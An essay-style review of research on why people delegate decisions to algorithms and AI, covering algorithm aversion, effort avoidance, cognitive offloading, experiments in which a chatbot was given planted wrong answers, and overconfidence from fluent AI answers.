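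Most people who knew nothing about the model's performance chose it. People became averse to it after seeing it make mistakes, so their aversion can slow delegation only where they find out about errors. The gardener may hear from the tax office within months, but the employee with the pension agent may never learn that another fund would have suited her better, and so would have no reason to lose confidence in the agent.

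### A little control

People will use a model they know to be imperfect if they can change its output a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test. They told everyone that a statistical model was available and that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to choose between using only the model's forecasts, unchanged, or only their own. Others who chose the model could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or overrule 10 of the 20. A last group saw every forecast from the model and could use it however they liked.

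Participants were much more likely to choose the model if they could modify it, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. In a second study, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. In a third, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, thought more highly of the model and were more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts.

People also like being able to adjust human advice. In a supplementary study, participants preferred using a previous participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

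A product that lets people make small changes could therefore persuade them to delegate most of a decision. The pension provider might let the employee move a tenth of her savings while its agent manages the rest. In the forecasting experiments, this limited control helped people because the model was better than they were. The experiments didn't test whether people would also accept a bad model if they could adjust it slightly.

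### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that people already rely on algorithms for routes, films, partners and investments, which seems at odds with the idea that people dislike them. In the paper's experiments, people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. The tasks included guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph and forecasting the popularity of songs. People changed their answers more in response to the same advice when they were told it came from an algorithm than when they were told it came from other people.

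This preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly did not show it. They gave less weight to the algorithm than ordinary participants did, which made them less accurate.

Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from what the researchers asked people to compare and what they let them see.

| Experiment | What people knew about the algorithm's errors | The alternative | Result |
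|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015, no prior experience | Nothing | Their own forecasts | Most chose the algorithm |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015, after seeing it perform | The results of earlier forecasts | Their own or another person's forecasts | Fewer chose the algorithm |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2016 | Its average error | Their own forecasts | More chose it if they could adjust it |
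| Logg and colleagues, 2019 | Nothing | Advice from other people | The algorithm's advice had more influence |

The two groups of researchers agree where their study designs overlap. People who have not seen an algorithm make mistakes are fairly willing to use it, and even more willing if the alternative is a stranger's opinion.

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the task. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists subjective and emotional tasks among the causes of aversion, citing experiments by Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann (2019). In these experiments, people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed to depend on feeling or taste than for tasks that seemed measurable. When the researchers presented a task as more objective, people became more willing to give it to an algorithm. For example, someone who would never let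 software choose her a partner might let it rank strangers by how closely their questionnaire answers match hers, although the software would be doing much the same thing.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes a single rule to explain these findings. Under this rule, people prefer AI only when they think that it is more capable than a human and that the task needs no attention to their individual circumstances; otherwise, they prefer the human. The paper tested the rule on 163 studies. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each study for how capable people would think the AI was and how much personal attention the task needed. People tended to prefer the AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales and working out the period of a painting. Because the ratings came from coders, the analysis is better evidence of which kinds of task go with each preference than of what the participants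 were thinking.

The rule fits the earlier experiments fairly well. Seeing a model make a mistake may make it seem less capable, and presenting a choice as a matter of measurement may make personal attention seem less necessary. But the rule does not explain why some participants chose the human forecaster even though they knew the model was more accurate.

### Reasons to keep the decision

Overconfidence is one reason people resist a machine's judgement. They may see clearly how well the machine performs but overestimate themselves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) includes people's belief that they can decide without advice among the reasons they underuse AI. Overconfidence would also help explain why participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments favoured an algorithm's judgement more strongly over other people's than over their own.

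The evidence on prediction gives little support to experts' confidence in their own judgement, though they have more reason than most people to be confident. Grove and Meehl found that clinicians' experience and training made little or no difference to how well they did against a formula. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and performed worse. They also cite a survey in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms when making clinical predictions. There is less evidence about experts using modern AI. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

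An expert can still have a sound reason to overrule a formula when she knows something about the case that the formula leaves out, but such cases are hard to recognise. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* observes that if people could systematically predict when an algorithm would be wrong, they could use that knowledge to improve it. A doctor's knowledge that her patient stopped taking his tablets last week is a much more reliable reason to overrule the formula than a general feeling that this patient is different.

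People may also want to make their own decisions even if they don't expect to make better ones. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) puts agency and control first among the personal causes of aversion. In 2017, Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot tested this preference with a simple task in which people could win or lose money and could either make the choices themselves or delegate them. Participants chose for themselves more often than they should have if they cared only about money. The researchers asked them how good they thought they were at the task and found that overconfidence did not explain the result. Participants also seemed to know that they were giving up money.

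Someone who knowingly pays to make her own choice isn't misjudging anything. If the gardener valued doing her own return at £5, then under the delegation rule she should keep doing it until the machine's error rate fell to 17.5%, instead of 30%. An observer who counted only money and mistakes would call this algorithm aversion. The preference for control therefore makes people delegate less, but it isn't always a bias, and it can persist even when people know exactly how good the machine is.

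### Is aversion fading?

*From Tools to Agents*, a 2025 review by Li, Lai and Wang, combined 287 results from experiments with more than 119,000 people, which compared reactions to an AI with reactions to a human doing the same job. On average, people were slightly less accepting of the AI, by 0.15 standard deviations, but the results varied widely. In a quarter of them, people were less accepting of the AI by more than 0.43 standard deviations, and in another quarter they were more accepting of it by more than 0.26.

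Acceptance rose by about 0.02 standard deviations for each later year of publication. Over a decade that would come to 0.2, more than the whole average aversion. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found a similar trend in 440 results from about 76,000 people. The average result was −0.21, but aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. The decline in aversion was clearest in judgements of the AI's competence.

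Some of the aversion may have come from the way the experiments were done. Zehnle and colleagues found weaker effects in more realistic studies, and they think research methods often produce the apparent resistance to AI. Li and colleagues found no such difference, but only 7 of their 287 results came from real-world settings. They also found that people accepted AI more readily when they could earn extra money by performing well. Perhaps people set aside their dislike of machines when mistakes would lose them money.

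People resist AI more when it carries out decisions than when it only gives advice. After allowing for other differences between studies, Li and colleagues found that acceptance was about a third of a standard deviation lower for AI that carried out decisions. If this holds for current agents, the pension employee will find it easier to accept a suggested fund than to let an agent move her money. Average resistance to AI could therefore fall while many people remain reluctant to let it act for them.

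People may be growing more accepting because they have become used to AI or because AI has improved. The evidence that familiarity increases acceptance is mixed. *Decoding algorithm appreciation*, by Mahmud and colleagues, found that among 327 people, those more familiar with algorithms also trusted them more, but this may be because people who already trust algorithms use them more often. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing a good but imperfect model perform made people less willing to use it. Whether familiarity increases acceptance therefore depends on what people see while they are getting used to the machine.

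There is stronger evidence that people accept AI more readily when they think it performs better. Of the features of AI that Li and colleagues examined, being presented as more capable than humans had the largest positive association with acceptance, at nearly half a standard deviation. *AI aversion or appreciation?* also treats perceived capability as a condition for preferring AI. Better systems also make fewer visible mistakes, which Dietvorst and colleagues identified as the main trigger for aversion. A tool that is right 99% of the time has only a 14% chance of making a mistake in its first 15 attempts.

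None of this proves that improvement caused the trend. The tasks and kinds of AI that researchers studied changed over the same years, and so did the public's impression of AI, which may overstate what a particular product can do. A better test would give people equal experience with systems of different accuracy, and would also follow people as they got used to a system that stayed the same. If acceptance rose only with accuracy, people would mostly be correcting an earlier mistake, but if it rose just as fast with a system that never improved, they would be growing more willing to delegate without any better reason.

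## Saving mental effort

People may also hand a decision to a machine to avoid thinking about it, whatever they believe about the machine's accuracy. If the gardener disliked mental work twice as much, she would stop checking sooner as the machine improved, and she would start delegating once it got no more than 45% of returns wrong, instead of 30%. Under the delegation rule, this is a bias only if she gives the effort too much weight.

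### Choosing the easier task

Psychologists had long assumed that people avoid mental work just as animals avoid physical work. Kool, McGuire and colleagues knew of no direct test, so they ran one in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010). In their first experiment, 43 people drew cards from either of two decks, 500 times in all. Each card showed a coloured number. If the number was blue, they had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck the colour usually stayed the same from card to card. In the other it changed nine times out of ten, so people had to keep switching between the two rules.

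Nobody told the participants about this difference, but they drew from the easier deck 68% of the time. They believed the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they weren't trying to finish early. Nor were they simply avoiding errors, since the 14 people who made more errors on the easier deck chose it 80% of the time. The 12 people who said they had noticed no difference between the decks, even after the researchers explained it, chose the easier one 71% of the time.

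The preference can take time to develop. In a second experiment, with a different task, people showed no preference in the first five-minute run but a strong one by the third. In another, people given a choice of subtraction problems picked the kind that needed no carrying 73% of the time. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* repeated the rule-switching experiment with 811 people, who chose the easier option 65% of the time. People with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more, so the preference is not just a sign of low ability.

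A small payment can outweigh the dislike of effort. Kool and colleagues designed a game that people could win by either filling or clearing a grid. Sometimes the grid suddenly changed, making the other goal quicker to reach, but switching goals meant reversing the rule for which key to press. Unpaid players stuck with the slower goal 43% of the time, but chose it only 34% of the time when starting a new game. Players paid one or ten cents for each game they finished stuck with the slower goal 32% of the time and chose it 30% of the time when starting a new game, too close to count as a difference.

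These experiments show a moderate preference for less mental effort, which depends on what else is at stake. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* describes experiments that took account of each person's skill. When the easier and harder versions of a task were fairly similar, participants as a group were largely indifferent, and some preferred the harder one. Kool and colleagues compare people who do crosswords for fun to weightlifters, who find the effort taxing but get something they value from it.

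It is less clear that thinking feels unpleasant in itself. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, pooled 170 studies and found that the more effortful people rated a task, the more it frustrated them. The link was very strong, at 0.85 on a standardised scale, but Grund, Roelle and Schmid, in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, call it premature to conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant. People also fail more often at hard tasks, and failure is frustrating too.

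Participants in Kool and colleagues' experiments had to do all the work themselves, whichever option they chose. The results make it likely that people would hand some work to a machine if they could, but don't show how much accuracy they would sacrifice to do so.

### Paying too much for reminders

Research on memory aids comes closer to measuring that sacrifice. Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), define offloading as physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Much offloading is sensible. In experiments described in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, people set more reminders when they had more to remember or when interruptions made them more likely to forget.

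Gilbert and his colleagues then devised a task that lets researchers calculate how often each person should use reminders. Participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order. As *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* illustrates, some circles appear in a different colour for two seconds to show that participants should later drag them to the edge of that colour. Participants can rely on memory and earn the full reward for each of these circles they get right, or set reminders and earn less.

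Suppose a participant earns 10 points for each circle she remembers without reminders, and she remembers 60% of them. She then averages 6 points per circle. If reminders let her get every circle right, she should use them when a circle remembered with them is worth 7 points and refuse them when it is worth 5. In three experiments published in 2020, Gilbert and colleagues found that people chose reminders more often than was best for their scores, even when they had a financial incentive to choose well.

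People may use too many reminders to save effort, but they may also have too little confidence in their own memory. In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, training people to judge their memory more accurately corrected their underconfidence, but they still used too many reminders. They may have wanted to save effort, or preferred a steady score to a higher but more variable one. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, call earlier training results mixed, but their own training improved people's choices after only five practice trials.

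People did delegate too much here, but the tool was almost perfectly reliable and they lost only some points. A reminder also leaves the thinking to its user, so someone reminded of a dentist's appointment at three still has to judge whether she needs the filling.

### A chatbot with planted errors

A chatbot can also supply the judgement. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) distinguish offloading, in which people use a tool to help their own reasoning, from cognitive surrender, in which they adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave propose treating AI as a System 3, which can support or replace the other two. Their experimental results are informative even if one rejects this theory.

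They ran three preregistered experiments, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance. Including a small additional online sample, 1,372 participants each attempted seven puzzles from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents.

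Participants with AI access could open a chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, beside each puzzle. They could ask it anything and were free to ignore its answer. Without the participants' knowledge, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious but wrong answer to the rest, each with a short, confident explanation.

In Study 1, 121 people worked alone in a laboratory and 238 worked there with the chatbot. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. Access to the chatbot therefore raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by about 14 when it was wrong (the paper's abstract gives 15). Access also made people more confident, even though half of the chatbot's answers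 were wrong.

These figures include puzzles for which people never opened the chat. They opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of the AI's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Press reports give the share of wrong answers that people accepted as about 80% or about 73%, and both figures come from the paper. Shaw told PsyPost that the 80% figure is from Study 1 and counts only puzzles for which people opened the chat (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*). The 73.2% figure covers the same kind of puzzle across all three studies, including one group that resisted wrong answers better because it received pay and feedback. In the combined data, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of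 the time.

In Study 1, people opened the chat for 52.8% of the puzzles with a wrong AI answer and followed 79.8% of those answers, so they accepted about 42% of all the planted errors. They would have got many of these puzzles wrong anyway, since people working alone got more than half wrong. The fall in accuracy suggests that only about 14 of the 42 errors per 100 puzzles were additional.

### Time limits, pay and trust

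In Study 2, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Everyone in both studies could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle, which showed how well they did alone.

| Group | Correct alone | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
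|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0%* | 20.4%* |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3%* | 12.1%* |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

*Only people who opened the chat at least twice.

Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but no more likely to ask the AI. They opened the chat for 50% of puzzles with the time limit and 54% without it, and accepted wrong AI answers about equally often (72% and 75%). The limit may have discouraged some people from using the chat, since typing a question also takes time. Time pressure most clearly made people worse at correcting the AI. In Shaw and Nave's combined analysis, it cut the share of wrong AI answers that people rejected and replaced with the right answer by about 12 percentage points, to 6%.

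Pay and feedback helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who got both rejected 42% of the wrong chatbot answers they saw, compared with 20% in the group that got neither, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. This fits the idea that people check more when accuracy is worth more to them, but the study didn't test pay and feedback separately. Feedback may have helped just by showing people that the chatbot was unreliable.

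People who trusted AI more were more likely to open the chat and to accept its errors. In the combined data, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust went with about four times the odds of accepting a wrong answer rather than correcting it. People who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were better at resisting the errors, as were those who scored higher on a short intelligence test. The link with need for cognition suggests that effort plays some part in surrender, but these are correlations. Participants also answered the questions about trust after the puzzles, so their answers may partly reflect how useful they had found the chatbot.

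### How much of this is a mistake?

Shaw and Nave classified a response as surrender if the person opened the chat and then gave its wrong answer. This would include someone who copied the answer at once, but also someone who worked through the explanation and found it convincing. It is therefore uncertain how many of these people scrutinised the answer as little as the definition of surrender requires.

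Accepting answers without checking them can also be a sensible policy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) notes that following AI advice is usually rational, which makes it hard to prove that people rely on it too much. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender isn't inherently irrational.

In Study 1, people with the chatbot got about 51% of the puzzles right, averaged over both kinds, compared with 46% for people without it. So access to an AI that was wrong half the time still improved their scores. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had used it in the same way, they would have got about 69% right. They would have done worse than people working alone only if it had been right less than about 36% of the time.

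The participants had no reason to expect so many errors. Most people who have used a chatbot would expect it to solve a short arithmetic puzzle, and current models nearly always can. Under the delegation rule, someone who expects an error rate of a few per cent and has little to lose should accept the answer unread. The researchers had to plant many errors to measure how people respond to them, so the acceptance rate cannot be used to estimate how often people are misled in ordinary use.

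The choice of puzzles also made the errors unusually hard to catch. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the one that seemed obvious, so anyone who checked it by asking whether it felt right would probably have accepted it. The chance of catching an error, *d* in the delegation rule, was therefore low. People might more easily notice a less intuitive error, such as a price of 40 cents for the ball. But language models often make plausible mistakes, and the same weakness would matter in any field where the AI's errors tend to match the user's first guess.

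The stakes were also low. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 earned nothing extra for a right answer, so checking may not have been worth even a little effort to them. The paid group in Study 3 provides stronger evidence of overreliance. Their accuracy was 64% on the puzzle they did alone and 63% on the puzzles with the chatbot, so the chatbot didn't help them overall. When they opened the chat, they still accepted 58% of its wrong answers, even though they had seen which of their earlier answers were wrong. But the reward was only twenty cents, so the experiment can't show how carefully people would check advice about a pension when thousands of pounds depended on it.

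*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people learn from a chatbot's record. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. Over the first four discussions, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The students found out the correct answer after each discussion. The second experiment was the same except that students never found out the correct answers.

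With feedback, people followed the always-right AI 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the two were about equally persuasive: people followed the always-wrong AI 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. People started out fairly willing to follow the AI and became more cautious only when they had evidence that it was wrong. The questions were also hard. In a trial run, another group of students got 47% of them right, about the same as guessing, since each question had only two options. Someone who can do no better than guess has little to lose by taking advice and little chance of spotting bad advice without help.

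These experiments suggest that the difficulty of telling good answers from bad ones matters at least as much as laziness. Making checking easier or more rewarding would be enough if people merely disliked it, but people who can't recognise an error when they look for one also need outside evidence of whether the answer is right.

There are signs of similar behaviour outside these experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them, and attributed this to students handing over the reasoning itself. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students describe turning to AI for more help when its earlier help had left them stuck. This worked for one student, because a newer model explained the error. Another found it hard to tell whether the AI was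 on the right track because it changed so much code at once. These accounts show how people can come to check less as they delegate more, but not how common this is or how the students would have managed without AI.

### Too many options

Another popular explanation is choice overload, the idea that a long list of options puts people off choosing. An employee with twenty pension funds to compare might be glad to let an AI pick one. In the best-known study, from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a stall in a shop where customers could taste jams from a display of either 6 or 24. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who stopped bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

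Later experiments often failed to find the effect. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 published and unpublished experiments and found an average effect of almost zero. Some experiments found that more options made people less willing to choose or less satisfied, while others found the reverse.

In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman used a meta-analysis to look for conditions that would explain the variation. They found that overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they were trying to choose with little effort. Choosing a pension fund may well meet several of these conditions. For example, an employee may struggle to choose among five funds if she doesn't know how much risk she wants, though she could quickly sort twenty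 if she only wanted the lowest charge.

Even where overload occurs, it does not necessarily make people delegate. These experiments mostly measured whether people put off choosing, how satisfied they were and whether they regretted their choice. Someone overwhelmed by twenty funds might ask an AI to choose, but she might also close the website and do nothing. Software that reduces the effort of choosing may not relieve the overload. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* tested two common aids, a filter based on people's preferences and a tool for building a shortlist, with between 6 and 24 options, and found that neither helped.

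### Tired of deciding

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions tires people, so they make later ones less carefully. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions* as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort. If this happens, people are likely to be most willing to delegate decisions to AI, and least willing to check its work, after a long day of making decisions.

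*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* traces the idea to the psychologist Roy Baumeister's theory that self-control draws on a limited supply of mental resources. Baumeister and his colleagues called the loss of these resources ego depletion. In a typical experiment, people who had just used self-control on one task gave up sooner, or did worse, on a second. But in a project published in 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same ego-depletion experiment with more than 2,000 people and found an average effect close to zero. A second project, published in 2021 and led by Kathleen Vohs, a prominent researcher on the theory, tested about 3,500 people in 36 laboratories and also found almost no effect.

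Workplace records seem at first to offer stronger evidence of decision fatigue. Israeli parole boards were more likely to release prisoners early in the day and just after a lunch break. Doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study of 605,835 forecasts of company earnings that linked making many forecasts in a day to lower accuracy.

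Such patterns can have other causes. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out in 2011 that the parole boards did not hear cases in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, tended to have their cases heard last before a break. Patients who see a doctor late in the day may have different illnesses from those who come in the morning, and financial analysts may issue most forecasts on days when a lot of unexpected news makes forecasting harder.

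Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, using records from a national telephone service whose staff judge how urgently callers need medical care. The work is difficult and repetitive, and variation in staff schedules made tiredness close to random in parts of the data. The researchers expected tired staff to fall back on their usual ratings and to treat more cases as urgent, but found no evidence of either. A weaker effect, or one limited to certain kinds of work, is still possible.

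The experiments on effort do not depend on this theory. People in Kool and colleagues' studies avoided the harder deck because it took more effort, whether or not using it would have left them with less energy for later. An employee near the end of a long pension form may press "let the agent decide" because she wants to finish, but she might be just as tempted to press it at the start.

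## Misjudging what one knows

Someone willing to check an AI's answer still has to notice that it needs checking. The gardener can't recalculate every line of every tax return, and she doesn't know how often the AI makes mistakes. She will look again if something bothers her, such as a total that seems too high, and otherwise file the return.

Her checking therefore depends on metacognition, which Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, define as the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance. This monitoring gives people signals, such as how difficult a task feels and whether it seems to be going well, which *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) describes as imperfect but usable. An employee notices that she can't remember whether her pension fund charges 0.4% or 0.7%, and looks the figure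 up.

### How a fluent answer removes doubt

Another signal is fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind or reads on the page. People usually recall familiar facts more easily than half-forgotten ones, so ease is a reasonable sign of knowledge, but it misleads when it has another cause, such as clear writing. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites research by Asher Koriat and Robert Bjork (2005), who found that people were strongly overconfident when material felt fluent. The employee may read a clear paragraph about why bond funds lose value when interest rates rise, feel she understands it, and be unable to explain it the next day.

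A chatbot's answer arrives before the user has struggled with the question. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), this weakens the signals of difficulty that normally make people check, especially if they are new to a subject. De Jong's *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) adds that people depend heavily on verbal signs of uncertainty, which language models tend not to give. A financial adviser unsure of a fund's charge would probably hesitate or offer to look it up, whereas a model could state an invented charge in the same even tone as a correct one.

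### Film questions that the AI got wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro report five experiments with 3,132 people. They tested whether AI makes people less willing to suspend judgement, which means saying "I don't know" instead of giving an answer. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers counted a blank, an "I don't know" or random typing as declining, and a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

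The researchers chose details that text on the internet rarely mentions, so that a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got the questions wrong almost every time. When asked which animal was on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, it gave a boar, a crocodile and a wolf on different occasions. The right answer was a sea monster or a griffin.

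In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants and showed anyone who asked for advice one of three stored answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could ask for advice.

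These people were no worse off for answering wrongly than for declining, so they had little reason to decline. In the other three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything by declining. Study 2 also asked people how confident they were in each answer. Study 3 dropped that question, which might have encouraged guessing, and reminded people of the payment rule every time. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines.

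| Group | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

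In Study 2, unpaid participants without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average. Those with AI rated theirs at 75.9, although they got only about a third as many questions right as those without it. Shaw and Nave also found that a chatbot raised people's confidence, but in their study half of the chatbot's answers were correct.

### What payment changed

Playing for money made people more careful with the AI. In Study 2, they asked for its advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions when they were playing for money and 5.4 when they were not. In Study 3, the averages were 4.5 and 5.3. In all three experiments, the share of questions that people with AI got right was also 5 to 7 percentage points higher when they were playing for money.

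Its effect on people's willingness to decline was less consistent. It made no clear difference in Study 2. In Study 3, people declined more often whether or not they had AI, and in Study 4 the increase was clear only among those who had AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted an interaction in which payment would make people decline questions more often, but less so if they had AI. None of the three experiments showed this interaction. In Study 3, for example, AI lowered the share of questions that people declined by 30 percentage points without payment and by 33 with it. The result depends on measuring the effect in percentage points. In relative terms, payment had a much larger effect on people with AI. In Study 3, they declined more than four times as often when paid, though still rarely.

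Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only for someone more than 50% likely to be right. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 reported an average confidence of 73.5. If they meant this as a percentage, answering was sensible given how sure they felt. But they were overconfident, and got only 17% of the questions right.

The mistake would have been expensive for its size. Based on the averages in Study 3, a participant would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it, compared with nothing for anyone who declined every question.

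### Deference or sensible delegation?

Marcoccia and colleagues tried to distinguish undue deference from sensible delegation by using an AI that was almost useless. People with the AI were less willing to say "I don't know", and this could not be because a reliable tool had given them the answers. They also answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have displaced some answers that would have been correct. Earlier research, by contrast, had found that people give too little weight to advice. They typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's opinion, when moving halfway would make them more accurate.

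However, like the people in Shaw and Nave's experiments, these participants had no reason to expect such a bad AI. So the AI's actual accuracy can't explain the result, but the accuracy they expected could. The effect of payment is better evidence of a mistake. The advice was no worse when money was at stake, yet people asked for it less and did better. This suggests that some of them had doubts or knowledge that they ignored when no money was at stake.

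The choice of model matters too. In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed on the hardest question, about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they often got the others right. For example, all three correctly answered that the team in *Bend It Like Beckham* wore red and white. A person who followed one of these models would have beaten most people who answered alone. The study's results therefore can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, and neither can Shaw and Nave's, which relied on planted errors. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, though doing so would then harm them less.

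Fluency is only one possible cause. People may have trusted the AI, or felt they had little to lose by repeating its answer, and the experiments can't separate these explanations. People's confidence may have jumped because the answer removed their doubt, but trust in the AI would also have raised it.

### Believing the model too much

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) studied more directly how wording affects belief. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which roughly indicate how likely it is to be right, but the text users read often doesn't convey this. A model might give its answer to one question a probability of 55% and its answer to another 99%, and explain both in the same assured way.

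*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* compares a language model's internal confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who read them, using two measures. The calibration gap is the difference in how accurately the model and its readers estimate its overall chance of being right. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A reader could know roughly how accurate the model is on average and still be unable to pick out the answers that need checking.

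People generally overestimated the model's accuracy, and more so when it gave longer explanations. When the researchers changed the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people misjudged its accuracy less. So part of the misjudgement comes from how developers present the answers, and they could reduce it without making the model more accurate. A pension chatbot that wrote "I'm not sure of this charge" beside the doubtful figures would show the employee which ones to check.

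### Guessing one's own score

People who use AI also have to judge how well they perform with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 reasoning problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5. In an earlier study, people who attempted the same problems without AI averaged 9.5.

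That earlier group had overestimated its scores by less, so the first experiment seemed to show that AI makes people more overconfident. The second experiment had its own comparison group and offered everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately. The 245 people with AI scored 13.3 and estimated 17.1. The 207 people without it scored 9.7 and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by almost four questions. AI raised scores and estimates by about the same amount, so this experiment gives no sign that it made people more overconfident.

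People were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. Those with AI were 86% confident on average when they were right and 83% when they were wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, choosing the one they were more confident in would be correct about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For people without AI, the figure was 61%. Someone who checks only the answers that feel doubtful will therefore miss many errors, and this would be nearly as true of work done without AI.

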